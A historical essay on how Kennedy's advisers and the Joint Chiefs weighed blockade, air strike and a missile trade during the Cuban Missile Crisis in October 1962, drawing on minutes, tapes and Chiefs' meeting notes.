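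Towards one o'clock Rusk said that the decision belonged to the president and that the group should give him properly worked-out alternatives, so the group split in two. U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, led the blockade group, with Thompson, Gilpatric, Martin, Meeker and Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence. Bundy led the air strike group, with Dillon, Acheson and Taylor. McCone declined to join Bundy's group because of his intelligence duties. The two groups worked separately until four o'clock and then criticised each other's plans.

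The blockade plan was further along, so the group discussed it first, for about two hours. Thompson pointed out that Moscow would need 24 hours between the announcement and the first interception to get orders to its captains. The group turned to Bundy's plan at about six and spent not much more than half an hour on it. Bundy remarked that it had been "much more fun" poking holes in the blockade plan. The test was uneven because the blockade's supporters had heard most of the objections by evening and had changed their plan to meet some of them, while Bundy's group got much less of this help.

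Officials also stopped treating the blockade and the air strike as alternatives. During the afternoon McNamara and other defence officials came to accept that a strike could still follow if the blockade failed, which Taylor had denied that morning. Meeker noticed that Robert Kennedy paid particular attention to this point. Kennedy had also said that afternoon that it would be better for their children and grandchildren to face the Soviet threat and eliminate it now. By the end of the day he firmly supported a blockade as the first step. Nobody had shown that a blockade would get the missiles out, but with a strike still possible afterwards, the plan no longer depended on the blockade alone. Rusk also preferred a blockade because he wanted a first move that gave both governments time to step back before one action drew them into the next.

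Bundy's group had meanwhile dropped the idea of hitting only the missile sites, which even its first proposers no longer supported. In the State Department's *Paper, October 20*, the group proposed hitting missiles, air defences, aircraft and nuclear stores together, then blockading the island and cutting off its fuel. Ball had argued on 18 October for warning Khrushchev first, but the group could not agree on whether to do so. One version of the plan gave him no notice, and the drafters admitted that they had been "unable to draft any advance warning which would carry conviction". The other gave him notice so that the world would not regard the United States as a reckless aggressor.

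### The two routes of 20 October

By Saturday morning, both courses the State Department group was considering began with a blockade. A general who had just come from there told the Joint Chiefs that one ended in an air strike three days later and the other in negotiations, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*. The Pentagon had also split into two planning teams. Admiral George Anderson, the head of the navy, had to lead the blockade team, and he protested to McNamara that a blockade was like locking the barn after the horse had gone.

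Kennedy came back on Saturday, a day earlier than his advisers had expected, and met them at half past two. According to the intelligence briefing that opens the minutes of the National Security Council (1962), sixteen medium-range missiles were now operational, and their crews could fire them about eighteen hours after a decision to do so.

McNamara then presented what he called the "blockade route". It aimed first to prevent any addition to the missiles in Cuba, and eventually to eliminate them through negotiation. He listed three disadvantages. It would take a long time to remove the missiles, it would cause serious political trouble at home, and it might make the United States look weaker. He also listed four advantages. It would cause the least trouble with the allies, it avoided the kind of surprise attack that was foreign to American tradition, and it was the only military course that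 suited a leader of the free world. It also avoided a sudden move that might provoke the Soviets and lead to general war.

By McNamara's own account, the blockade did worst at removing the missiles, the one thing everybody in the room wanted, and none of its four advantages concerned that goal. He was asking Kennedy to accept a slower and less certain removal in return for less danger and less damage to the alliance.

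Kennedy immediately saw a drawback to a blockade. He said that if he left the missile sites alone, there would be some fifty operational missiles in Cuba by the middle of December. Taylor argued that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles, because the Soviets would soon camouflage them. Ball hoped that photographs might show there were no warheads in Cuba yet, in which case a blockade could keep them out. Taylor replied that the Soviets could fly warheads in, and McNamara said that the Americans should then shoot the plane down.

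Sorensen denied that it was the last chance. He said the build-up would end if, as everyone seemed to agree, the Soviets did not force their way through. McNamara had cited that day's intelligence estimate and Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador in Moscow, in support of this forecast. A few days earlier, State Department officials had called the opposite "certain". The case for a blockade depended heavily on the new forecast, but the minutes give no evidence for it. The danger had also shifted to other places more than it had decreased, since McCone's intelligence board had written on 19 October that the Soviets would almost certainly put strong pressure on the United States elsewhere.

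Bundy handed Kennedy the paper on the "air strike route". Robert Kennedy told his brother that Bundy, Taylor and the Joint Chiefs supported it, as did Dillon and McCone with minor variations. Taylor stressed that aircraft could also catch the Soviet bombers, which were lined up in the open. McNamara answered that a strike would destroy at most two-thirds of the missiles. The Chiefs' version, with 800 sorties, would kill several thousand Russians and probably lead to an invasion. Kennedy agreed that it would bring a major Soviet response. But, as he had told the Joint Chiefs the day before, a blockade might also bring trouble over Berlin, so the risk there was less useful for choosing between the two options than one might expect.

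Robert Kennedy proposed combining a blockade with an air strike. The navy would blockade Cuba and wait a short time. If the Soviets went on building, the Americans would warn them that the missiles were about to be destroyed, and then destroy them. The warning removed the comparison with Pearl Harbor. Gilpatric doubted that a limited use of force like a blockade could be combined with an air strike, and McNamara thought an ultimatum too risky. By the end of the discussion, most speakers wanted to begin with a blockade, but they disagreed widely about what should follow.

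| Adviser | First step | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara | Blockade | Negotiations, with something offered in return for the missiles |
| Rusk | Blockade | An inspected freeze; a strike only once Soviet and allied reactions were clear |
| Stevenson | Blockade | An offer to give up the missiles in Turkey and the Guantanamo base |
| Robert Kennedy | Blockade | A short wait, then a strike if building continued |
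| Thompson | Blockade | A strike, after time for Russians to leave the sites |
| McCone | Blockade | A strike if the Soviets had not dismantled the missiles within 72 hours |
| Bundy | Air strike | Surveillance and a blockade, to stop the Soviets sending more |

Kennedy said he was ready to go ahead with the blockade and to prepare for an air strike by Monday or Tuesday. He thought he would know by then whether work on the missile sites had stopped. He also told the planners to limit the strike to missiles and missile sites because he could live with the bombers, although Bundy's group had just given up that limited strike as dangerous.

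A blockade could hold such a group together because it let the members put off their argument with one another. McCone telephoned Kennedy that evening and, according to McCone's memorandum, the president said he had decided to follow the course McCone had recommended. McCone had recommended a 72-hour ultimatum, but the minutes record no decision to issue one, and Kennedy never did.

### Minutes against tapes

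Kennedy held this meeting upstairs in his living quarters, where he could not record, so historians have to rely on the minutes. The records of 18 October, which include both a tape and a memorandum by McCone, show what a written account can omit. McCone wrote that Kennedy was "non-committal" that morning, but on the tape Kennedy talks through his plan for a Saturday air strike. McCone may fairly have taken this as thinking aloud, but he left it out of the memorandum, along with his own comments.

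Accounts of meetings that were not taped sometimes contradict each other. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19*, list Robert Kennedy and McCone on the team that favoured an attack. Meeker does not put Robert Kennedy in either group, and he says that McCone asked to be excused. Meeker's version is better because he was there, whereas the notes are somebody's handwritten summary, made in 1976, of what Taylor told his colleagues afterwards.

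Taylor also told the Chiefs that Rusk, McNamara and Stevenson had cast the "decisive votes" on 20 October, but the minutes record no vote. The Council's formal record of action records no decision, only a discussion of alternative courses. There is little doubt that there was a decision, though, because by Taylor's account Kennedy told him, "I know that you and your colleagues are unhappy with the decision".

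Minutes record final positions and instructions well, and a surviving draft gives wording more exactly than a noisy tape can. Neither is a good record of hesitation, tone or who persuaded whom, so they cannot settle whether Kennedy had decided before the meeting began, as some scholars believe. Mistakes can also be impossible to trace. In one passage of the minutes of 20 October, Kennedy is willing to discuss withdrawing missiles from "Turkey and Greece". Greece had no Jupiter missiles, and without a tape nobody can tell whether Kennedy or the note-taker made the error.

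### What the missiles would cost

On 20 October, McNamara said that the United States could negotiate the missiles out of Cuba only if it was prepared to offer something in return. He said it would have to give up its Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and possibly accept a time limit on its use of Guantanamo, the American naval base in Cuba. The day before, he had said several times that the United States would probably have to concede even more. His deputy, Gilpatric, had also considered a final settlement that exchanged the Jupiters for the Soviet missiles, according to notes of 18 October published by the National Security Archive.

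Dillon thought any such concession would be too great. Stevenson wanted to offer concessions immediately, including the evacuation of Guantanamo. Kennedy sharply refused to give up Guantanamo because he thought the world would conclude that the Americans were frightened. He was much closer to Stevenson on the Jupiters than his manner suggested. He agreed that "at an appropriate time" the United States would have to acknowledge that it was willing to take its missiles out of Turkey and Italy if the Russians raised the matter.

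According to the closing passage of the National Security Council's minutes, Kennedy said the Americans would have to persuade the Turks and Italians that withdrawing the Jupiter missiles was not a retreat, perhaps by assigning Polaris submarines to their defence instead. He asked Nitze to study the difficulties a withdrawal would cause in NATO. But he ended the meeting by saying that the United States should not open negotiations with an offer to withdraw the missiles. His disagreement with Stevenson over the Jupiters was about which side should raise a withdrawal first, and when.

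On 21 October Kennedy described one way a missile trade might happen. The Americans could begin by frightening the United Nations representatives with the prospect of all kinds of action. When somebody then proposed a resolution to withdraw missiles from Cuba, Turkey and Italy, the United States could consider supporting it. Kennedy was therefore thinking about a trade before the public knew of the crisis, although he had promised nothing and the Turks knew nothing about it.

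### Putting the aim into words

A speech announcing a blockade had to state the blockade's purpose, which the advisers had not agreed on. On 20 October, Rusk suggested that the objective was "an immediate freeze" of the missile capability in Cuba, with United Nations teams stationed at the sites to check it. When the group went through Sorensen's draft, they settled on a similar objective for the president to announce, halting "offensive missile preparations in Cuba". Read strictly, this objective would have left sixteen operational missiles in place.

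Ball wanted the navy to stop oil shipments from the start, but Rusk objected that this would blur the distinction between eliminating the missiles and bringing down Castro's government. Unlike a ban on missile parts, an oil ban would have hurt the whole island, and the Soviets could reasonably have taken it for an attempt to overthrow their ally. Kennedy preferred to wait, possibly as long as a week, before stopping oil, and the group kept economic pressure out of that part of the speech. A few days earlier, Castro's fall had been the maximum objective in the blockade paper.

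Nobody had renounced the aim of overthrowing Castro, however. Rusk said only that the United States was not seeking it "at this time". After the meeting McCone told Robert Kennedy that they must not lose sight of that aim, and Robert Kennedy called him that evening to say that the president agreed. The president was keeping it out of this operation so that Khrushchev could give way on the missiles without also abandoning Cuba.

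The next day the group worked through a third draft of the speech. According to the National Security Council's minutes of that meeting, published by the State Department, Rusk again asked for an inspected standstill, followed by talks. Kennedy asked why they could not start by demanding that the Soviets remove the missiles, and settle for less later if they had to. McNamara said they would have to invade to get that result. Kennedy replied that he was talking about dismantling the missiles already in Cuba.

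The public aim grew overnight from a freeze to the removal of the weapons, while the chosen option was still a blockade. Kennedy seems to have been thinking as a bargainer, since he could soften a demand for removal much more easily than he could toughen a demand for a freeze. But McNamara also had a point, since a blockade could not directly achieve removal. He also held that the United States could not lift the blockade while the weapons remained.

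Smaller changes in wording also mattered. Dillon and McCone wanted to stop all military equipment, but Kennedy limited the blockade to offensive missile equipment, at least until he saw how the Soviets reacted. Rusk preferred "quarantine" to "blockade" because it avoided a comparison with the Soviet blockade of Berlin. According to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*, Anderson told the Chiefs that calling it a quarantine also let them escalate to a blockade later. Kennedy also cut the number of missiles, the phrases about the horrors of war and an invitation to a summit meeting from the speech.

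A sentence in the draft about Soviet missiles in Cuba reminded Kennedy of the American missiles in Italy. Rusk replied that the United States had sent them only after Soviet missiles were already threatening its allies. Dillon contradicted him, recalling that the United States had sent them to Europe because it had so many that it "did not know where to put them".

### The speech of 22 October

On Monday afternoon Kennedy was still looking for strong reasons to act. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had sent his first reaction to the plan. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1962), Kennedy remarked that Macmillan's message contained the best case for doing nothing.

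That evening Kennedy told the country that he aimed to prevent the use of the missiles and to secure their "withdrawal or elimination" from the hemisphere. He announced a quarantine on offensive military equipment bound for Cuba, and said he was not denying Cubans the necessities of life, as the Soviets had tried to do in Berlin in 1948. Much as McNamara had proposed, he said he would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba as a Soviet attack on the United States and retaliate against the Soviet Union. He said further action would be justified if the military preparations continued. He set no deadline and did not mention the Jupiters.

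Kennedy demanded that Khrushchev halt and eliminate the threat, and that the Soviets promptly dismantle and withdraw all offensive weapons in Cuba, supervised by United Nations observers. He would not lift the quarantine until they had done so. Kennedy kept the halt and the inspectors that Rusk had proposed, but made them part of a demand for removal.

The phrase "all offensive weapons" also covered more than the missiles. Kennedy named the Soviet bombers as part of the threat in the same speech, two days after telling his advisers that he could live with them. He kept to the wider demand, so the quarantine outlasted the thirteen days.

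## What the military planners' papers show

Kennedy announced a blockade but kept an air strike and an invasion in reserve, and the Joint Chiefs and their staffs had to work out what each would require. Their papers show why the plan for the small strike that attracted him on the first day kept growing.

### Notes from lost transcripts

The main source is weak. It is a 1993 typescript of handwritten notes that somebody took in 1976 from transcripts of the Chiefs' meetings, and the transcripts are apparently gone. The National Security Archive's *Joint Staff Letter, 25 January 1993* (1994) dates their destruction to August 1974, but then nobody could have taken notes from them in 1976. Ronald Haron's letter *Joint Staff Compliance with the JFK Assassination Records Collection Act* (1997) says a Joint Staff official gave the date as 1978, which fits better.

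Censors have cut some lines of the notes, and others are illegible. In the State Department's text for 19 October, the Chiefs seem to vote on the question "Trade Cuba?", which makes no sense. Walter Poole's official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2011) describes the same discussion as one about invasion, so the word was almost certainly "Invade". The notes are therefore much less reliable for anyone's exact words than for numbers and decisions that other papers confirm.

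### Plans on the shelf

On the afternoon of 15 October, before any of them had heard about the missiles, McNamara told the Chiefs that Kennedy wanted no military action for three months. McNamara thought action within thirty days very unlikely, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 15*. They then went through their plans for attacking Cuba.

Admiral Dennison, the Atlantic commander, was in charge of three operational plans, or OPLANs. OPLAN 312 was an air attack, for which 152 aircraft would be available within six hours, 384 within twelve and 470 within a day. OPLAN 314 was a full invasion around Havana by airborne, infantry, armoured and Marine units, and needed 18 days of preparation. OPLAN 316 was a hurried version of the same invasion, with paratroopers landing after five days and Marines after eight.

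McNamara disliked the 18 days. He reminded the Chiefs of 1956, when Britain and France let three months pass between Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal and their attack. He did not want the United States to declare that it would act and then wait while Cuba prepared and world pressure mounted. But moving faster was hard, because a Marine regiment in California needed 20 days' notice and then an 18-day voyage. The Chiefs also had not decided whether to land near Havana, where the defences were strongest, or to land elsewhere and reach the capital three weeks later. Poole finds it surprising that they were still debating this after months of planning.

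The officers' invasion plans also had a political aim, to change the government of Cuba. On 2 October McNamara told the Chiefs that any operation would be meant either to remove Soviet weapons or to overthrow Castro, and asked them to concentrate on overthrowing Castro because that was harder. These were the invasion plans available two weeks later, when Kennedy wanted to know how to get rid of some missiles.

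### Five packages

After the evening meeting of 16 October, McNamara asked how many sorties each of five possible air attacks would need. Joint Staff officers worked through the night and gave the Chiefs their answers the next morning, as the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 17* show.

| Package | Targets | Estimated sorties |
|---|---|---|
| I | MRBMs and nuclear storage sites | 52 |
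| II | The above, plus MiG-21 fighters and Il-28 bombers | 104 |
| III | The above, plus other aircraft, anti-aircraft missiles, short-range and coastal missiles, and missile boats | 194 |
| IV | All significant military targets, except those that mattered only for an invasion | 474 |
| V | Everything the air force should hit before an invasion | 2,002 |

The estimate for Package I allowed little more than two aircraft for each of 23 targets. It also left out fighter escorts, attacks on air defences and flights to photograph the damage. When the staff added these several days later, all the totals rose substantially. "You are defeating yourselves with your own cleverness, gentlemen," said Taylor, who was furious that the White House already had the earlier, lower totals.

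Poole wonders whether the staff kept the estimates for the two smallest packages low to make them attractive to civilians. That would be odd, since the staff's superiors opposed the smallest package, and a rushed night's work explains the omissions just as well. Whatever the reason, the State Department's paper on a 50-sortie strike almost certainly relied on the mistaken estimate for Package I, so for several days Kennedy's advisers compared the blockade with an air strike that nobody could have carried out at that size.

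By 20 October, the Chiefs' preferred strike had reached 800 sorties. The next day the air commander wanted 350 sorties to attack the missiles alone, or 500 to destroy the fighters and bombers too. The last estimates, which the Chiefs approved on 27 October, ranged from 168 sorties to put six MRBM sites out of action to 508 for all the offensive weapons. Nobody suggested again that 52 sorties would be enough. The totals are hard to compare because the task kept changing. Reconnaissance planes found more sites, and putting a site out of action takes less bombing than destroying every missile on it.

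### The strike Kennedy wanted

The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16* show that by the first afternoon the Chiefs already preferred doing nothing to hitting only the MRBMs. The next day they gave McNamara their reasons in writing. If the United States spared Cuba's aircraft, those aircraft could bomb Florida or Puerto Rico, the garrison at Guantanamo, and the troops gathering for an invasion. The Chiefs called this "an unacceptable risk".

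According to the notes of 17 October, they also wanted their opposition on record because otherwise, "if things went wrong, they might get the blame". They still had military grounds for it, since the Il-28s could carry nuclear bombs and the attackers could achieve surprise only once.

But Kennedy kept returning to the small strike. On 18 October Taylor asked him to drop it, and afterwards told the Chiefs that the meeting had agreed on Package III, IV or V (the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 18*). Taylor was probably too hopeful, because on the tape of that meeting Kennedy is still considering one of the smaller strikes, and two days later he ordered plans for an attack on the missiles alone. On 26 October Taylor passed on a question from McNamara about how many sorties it would take to knock out just six sites, and indicated that McNamara and the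 White House preferred such a limited strike. The Chiefs replied that they were completely opposed and wanted to attack all the offensive weapons, because that "moves to the heart of the Cuban problem".

Kennedy thought that a smaller attack was less likely to start a larger war. The Chiefs doubted this, and they had some support from the latest intelligence estimate, which predicted about the same Soviet reaction whatever the size of the attack. If that was right, a small strike was nearly as dangerous as a big one and achieved less. But the estimators had been badly wrong about Khrushchev in September. McNamara also expected the Chiefs' wide strike to kill several thousand Russians, and Khrushchev would very likely have cared how many died.

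### The briefing of 21 October

On Sunday morning General Walter Sweeney, who would have directed the air attack, explained the plan to Kennedy. Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) records his figures. About eight aircraft would attack each of five anti-aircraft missile sites near the Soviet missiles, and twelve would cover each of three fighter airfields, for a total of about 100 sorties with replacements. Six aircraft would then attack each of the 32 to 36 known launchers, adding about 250 sorties. Accounts of the briefing differ, since Poole counts only the 250 and Taylor told the Chiefs that Sweeney needed "an additional 150 planes" for the missiles. The notes from the meeting are the best guide because they show how Sweeney reached his totals.

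Sweeney was certain the strike would be successful, but he did not expect it to destroy every known missile. Taylor said the best they could offer was to destroy 90 per cent of them. The day before, he had told the Chiefs he would assure Kennedy that they had "every reasonable chance" of hitting them all. American intelligence had located about 30 missiles and assumed that there were about 48 on the island. At best, the strike would have destroyed about 27 and left about 21, most of them in places the Americans did not know about.

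There were in fact fewer missiles. Poole counts 36 medium-range missiles delivered to Cuba, and none of the longer-range ones arrived. Kennedy could not have known that, and even with fewer missiles, a very good strike would probably have missed several.

CIA officers added that between eight and twelve missiles were operational and could be launched at two and a half to four hours' notice, including a countdown of 20 to 40 minutes. The Soviets would have ten minutes' warning of the first wave of American aircraft and forty minutes' warning of the second. A Soviet crew with only the countdown left might therefore launch before the second wave arrived.

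Taylor, Sweeney and McNamara all told Kennedy that more strikes would have to follow on later days and that these would lead "inevitably" to an invasion. Sweeney wanted to attack immediately and McNamara did not, so their agreement carries some weight. Their prediction removed the main attraction of the small strike, the chance that it would be over in an afternoon. Kennedy accepted that any strike should probably include the fighters and bombers. Taylor reported this to the Chiefs as a promise to "do the whole job", according to the State Department's notes of that day.

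Kennedy had chosen the blockade the day before the briefing, but the briefing changed his fallback option. If the blockade failed, he would be ordering the start of a war in Cuba. He still told Sweeney to be ready from Monday morning.

### Ready but not committed

By Monday the services had packed nearly 500 tactical aircraft into four Florida bases. That day McNamara approved loading Marines onto transports in California and moving armoured troops from Texas to Georgia, near the port of Savannah. Kennedy could reverse all these moves. For the time being he refused to take any open step towards an invasion, so the Chiefs could not requisition merchant ships or call up the 122,000 reservists they estimated they needed.

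On 25 October the Chiefs gave McNamara their preparation times. They needed two hours to attack the anti-aircraft missile sites, twelve hours for a full air attack, and seven days, counted from the first air strike, for an invasion. Most of the seven days would be used to destroy air defences so that transport planes could drop paratroopers without being shot down. Kennedy had asked for a shorter interval. The staffs tried to reduce it to five days, but General Wheeler reported that shipping and loading made this impossible.

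McNamara had also arranged for the reserve transport squadrons to be mobilised only when the bombing began. The order to bomb would thus have started both the call-up and the countdown to a landing. The blockade started neither, which is a practical reason Kennedy could choose it while his advisers disagreed about what to do next.

Waiting had drawbacks. An air force inspector found the planes at Key West packed so closely together that they made an excellent target for a Cuban raid. The Chiefs accepted the danger because aircraft based there could strike sooner. The main Marine force, 11,000 men in 21 ships, did not get permission to leave California until 25 October. If the earlier estimate of an 18-day voyage was right, those Marines would have arrived about a week after the invasion date the Chiefs soon proposed.

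The planners also misjudged the forces they would face in Cuba. On 22 October Taylor said that "if we can't lick the Cubans with what we already have", the country was in terrible shape. American intelligence had greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island. The National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* recounts that it also missed nearly 100 tactical nuclear weapons, including some on cruise missiles 15 miles from Guantanamo. On 2 November Taylor estimated that an invasion without nuclear weapons would cause 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days. If the defenders used nuclear weapons, he wrote, there was "no experience factor" on which to base an estimate.

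### What the leaders told the planners

The Chiefs changed their plans in response to some political limits. On the morning of 19 October they planned to give Harold Macmillan, and possibly the West German chancellor, two hours' warning of a surprise attack. That afternoon Taylor passed on Robert Kennedy's complaint about another Pearl Harbor, and LeMay and Anderson agreed to wait 24 hours so that the United States could inform its allies. This only partly met the objection, since the Cubans and Russians would still get no warning. Two days later Taylor was still telling his colleagues that a "Pearl Harbor complex" had affected the good people at the White House.

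The Chiefs also opposed any further steps to control the use of the Jupiter missiles. On 21 October Kennedy wanted to be sure that nobody would fire them without his permission, even if the Soviets attacked them. The next day, despite the Chiefs' opposition, he had a message sent telling General Norstad to destroy the missiles or make them unusable if there was a danger of an unauthorised launch.

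The quarrel over naval operations became personal on the evening of 23 October, when McNamara went to the navy's command centre and questioned Admiral Anderson closely. Anderson recalled suggesting, as a joke, that McNamara go back to his quarters and leave the matter to the navy. Gilpatric remembered Anderson saying it angrily, with a reference to John Paul Jones, a naval hero of the American Revolution. According to the National Security Archive's day-by-day collection, *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), McNamara the following night required ships that met a Soviet vessel to report to Anderson, who had to contact McNamara before anyone boarded it.

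The Chiefs understood Kennedy's fear for Berlin but thought it exaggerated. Poole believes they were right, because there is no evidence that Soviet leaders prepared any reprisal there. This is a fair point against Kennedy's forecast, but the forecast was never tested because the United States did not carry out an air raid.

The planners learned of the change in aims late and secondhand. On 25 October Taylor told the Chiefs that the civilians had talked the week before as if the blockade would bring down Castro. Now Rusk was saying that the blockade would have done its job if it kept out offensive weapons. The Chiefs had wanted Castro gone since 1960, so this must have looked like a retreat to them.

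### The last weekend

Kennedy's advisers and the Chiefs had also planned separately for the loss of a U-2. On 23 October the Chiefs decided to keep flying after a first loss and to consider attacking all the anti-aircraft sites after a second. Taylor then returned from the White House with guidance that, unusually, called for force sooner than the Chiefs' plan did, with immediate retaliation against the site most likely to be responsible (the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JSC meetings, October 23*).

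On October 27 Soviet forces shot down a U-2, and Taylor asked whether to destroy a site. LeMay said no, because they had "little to gain and a lot to lose". Wheeler feared that Khrushchev might fire a missile in return. Taylor said they had all recommended retaliation on the 23rd, but the note-taker added that he was misremembering (the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*). The Chiefs' reluctance was consistent with their dislike of small attacks of every kind.

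The Chiefs wanted the large strike. That afternoon they drafted a recommendation to carry out OPLAN 312 by Monday 29 October unless there was clear proof that the Soviets were dismantling the missiles. According to the JFK Library's summary of the ExComm meeting, the invasion would follow seven days later. McNamara told the Chiefs he would accept a strike "after a reasonable period of time" but not "now". When Taylor presented the paper to the ExComm, Robert Kennedy said "Well, I'm surprised!" as a joke, because everybody knew by then what the Chiefs would recommend.

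Taylor returned at half past six and told the Chiefs that Kennedy was "seized with the idea" of trading the Turkish missiles for the Cuban ones, and seemed to be the only person in favour of it. Nothing in the notes suggests that the Chiefs also learned of the secret offer Kennedy approved that evening with a few advisers, including Gilpatric from their own department.

The next morning LeMay wanted to see the president and press for Monday's attack, which he called the last chance before the missiles became fully operational. Wheeler said his staff believed all the MRBM sites were already operational. At about 9:30 somebody passed round a news-agency tape of Khrushchev's broadcast announcing the withdrawal (the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 28*). LeMay suspected that this was a charade and that the Soviets would keep some weapons in Cuba. Anderson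 complained that the promise not to invade left Castro free to make trouble in Latin America. McNamara, Gilpatric and Nitze answered that the United States had come out in a much stronger position. LeMay still wanted to go to the White House, but the others decided to wait for the day's reconnaissance photographs.

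## What the recordings of 23 to 27 October show about trading missiles

### The blockade at sea

Kennedy signed the blockade order on the evening of 23 October, after the OAS backed it by 19 votes to none, and it took effect at ten the next morning. The navy assigned twelve destroyers to an arc 500 miles from the eastern tip of Cuba, out of range of the Soviet bombers on the island. The navy planned to stop the *Kimovsk* and the *Gagarin* first and then the *Poltava*, which might be carrying missiles, according to its report in the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*.

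The quarantine stopped none of the Soviet ships that turned back. During the ExComm's meeting on 24 October, reports arrived that some ships had halted or reversed course, and Kennedy ordered the navy to intercept nothing for at least an hour, as Bundy (1962) noted in *Record of Action of the Third Meeting of the Executive Committee*. The ships were more than 500 nautical miles from the line when they turned, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, although Rusk later made the moment famous as one when the two sides stood eyeball to eyeball. Khrushchev had ordered the ships back before he sent Kennedy an angry letter that day, which Kennedy took to mean that they were coming through. The Americans could read the letter but not Khrushchev's milder orders, and they learned of the ships' movements some hours late.

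On 25 October McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that the Soviets seemed to have accepted the blockade. According to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 25*, he wanted to establish the right to board by stopping, say, a British ship and then immediately a Soviet one, preferably one carrying weapons. But by then most of the Soviet ships had turned round, and about half of those still coming were tankers. The navy let one tanker, the *Bucharest*, go on to Cuba after it identified itself, because oil was not on the banned list.

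That afternoon the advisers argued about whether to stop an East German passenger ship. McNamara advised against it because the navy might have to fire on or ram a ship with some 1,500 people on board. Kennedy let the ship through, but said the only argument against stopping it was that U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, had asked both sides to avoid incidents while he arranged talks. The next day the navy boarded the *Marucla*, a Lebanese freighter that had loaded in a Soviet port. This showed that the Americans would board ships, without forcing Khrushchev to react to the boarding of a Soviet one.

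### By invasion or by trade

The blockade kept weapons out but did nothing about the missiles already in Cuba. Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, warned Rusk on 25 October that Moscow wanted the Americans to drop the blockade while the missiles stayed (Hilsman (1962), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research*). McNamara feared that long talks in New York would produce a "plateau" from which it would be hard to take new action.

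Robert Kennedy now doubted that the navy should stop a Soviet ship at all. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Fifth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) shows that he thought it might be better to bomb the missiles, and that Dillon agreed any confrontation should take place in Cuba rather than on the high seas. Many advisers had chosen the blockade because it seemed less dangerous than bombing. But if stopping a Soviet ship might also start a fight, and that fight would be over a ship rather than the missiles, the blockade looked less attractive the more strictly they enforced it.

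The Americans could also have tightened the blockade by banning oil. On 26 October McNamara and Ball wanted to make this the next step. Rusk asked for at least a day's delay for the sake of U Thant's talks, and Dillon objected that an oil ban would lead back to stopping Soviet ships. The group put off the decision.

Kennedy said that morning that he doubted the quarantine alone would get the missiles out of Cuba, and that only an invasion or a trade would (the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Sixth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962)). Stevenson predicted that the Russians would ask the Americans to guarantee Cuba's territory and remove the missiles in Turkey. McCone objected to linking the two sets of missiles, because those in Cuba were "pointed at our heart". Kennedy noted that Stevenson had little support.

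A guarantee not to invade Cuba looked easier to give. When Kennedy asked whether the United States could make that commitment, Rusk replied that it already had, by signing the United Nations Charter and the Americas' defence treaty. McCone disliked any settlement that left Castro in control, but Bundy said the objective was to get the missiles out, and Kennedy agreed. Removing the missiles mattered more to Kennedy than Castro's fall, but he had not given up on the second aim. At the same meeting he suggested reviving Operation Mongoose to plan for Cuba after Castro.

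### Khrushchev's two messages

Khrushchev's long, emotional private letter reached the American embassy in Moscow on the afternoon of 26 October and the White House that evening. He compared the crisis to a rope with a knot of war in it, which would tighten the harder the two men pulled, until neither could untie it. He proposed that he declare that Soviet ships bound for Cuba carried no weapons, and that Kennedy declare that the United States would not invade Cuba or support anyone else who meant to. Khrushchev (1962) wrote in *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* that then "the necessity for the presence of our military specialists in Cuba would disappear."

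Khrushchev did not write that he would remove the missiles. The Americans got that part from Alexander Fomin, a Soviet embassy official whom they believed to be a senior intelligence officer. Over lunch the same day, Fomin asked John Scali, a television reporter, whether Washington would promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviets withdrew the missiles for good. Scali told Rusk, and the advisers read Khrushchev's letter with Fomin's proposal in mind.

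On Saturday morning Moscow radio broadcast a different offer. The Soviet Union would remove the weapons that Kennedy called offensive, and the United States would remove its "analogous means from Turkey". Inspectors chosen by the United Nations Security Council would check both withdrawals, with the consent of Cuba and Turkey. The Soviet Union would promise not to invade Turkey, and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev (1962), in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, suggested finishing in two or three weeks, or a month at most.

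Khrushchev's public offer was much better as a contract than his private letter, because he said plainly that the missiles would be removed, who would check, and roughly when. But he was now also publicly asking for the Jupiters to be removed.

### The argument of 27 October

The tapes of that Saturday are unusually full. Bundy transcribed them 25 years later, and the scholar James Blight shortened and annotated the transcript for Bundy and Blight (1987), *October 27, 1962*. Bundy was hardly neutral, since he had spent much of the day disagreeing with the president, but a White House official's summaries from the time give the same outline. Censors removed most of the military numbers, and some speakers are impossible to identify.

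| Speaker | In the morning | By the evening |
|---|---|---|
| President Kennedy | The public offer will look fair, so do not simply reject it | Answer the private letter first and keep the trade in reserve |
| Bundy | Answer the private letter; a trade would damage NATO | Unchanged |
| Thompson | Refuse to discuss the Turkish bases | Unchanged, with more pressure on Khrushchev |
| Robert Kennedy | Settle Cuba first and discuss Turkey afterwards | Accept the private offer and say nothing to NATO about Turkey for a day |
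| Rusk | Treat Turkey as a separate matter for NATO | Prefer a settlement on Cuba alone, but warn the allies it may not be possible |
| Nitze | Discuss only Cuba | Unchanged, with a total blockade as one alternative to a trade |
| McNamara | Keep up the pressure | Disarm the Jupiters before any attack on Cuba |
| Ball | Do not raise the Jupiters with the Turks | Accept the trade |
| McCone | Reject the public offer | Accept the trade, with a threat attached |

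When Kennedy first read a news report of the broadcast aloud, the others thought the report was mistaken. Once they had to take the broadcast seriously, Bundy advised telling Khrushchev that they preferred his "interesting proposals of last night", which was the answer they sent that evening.
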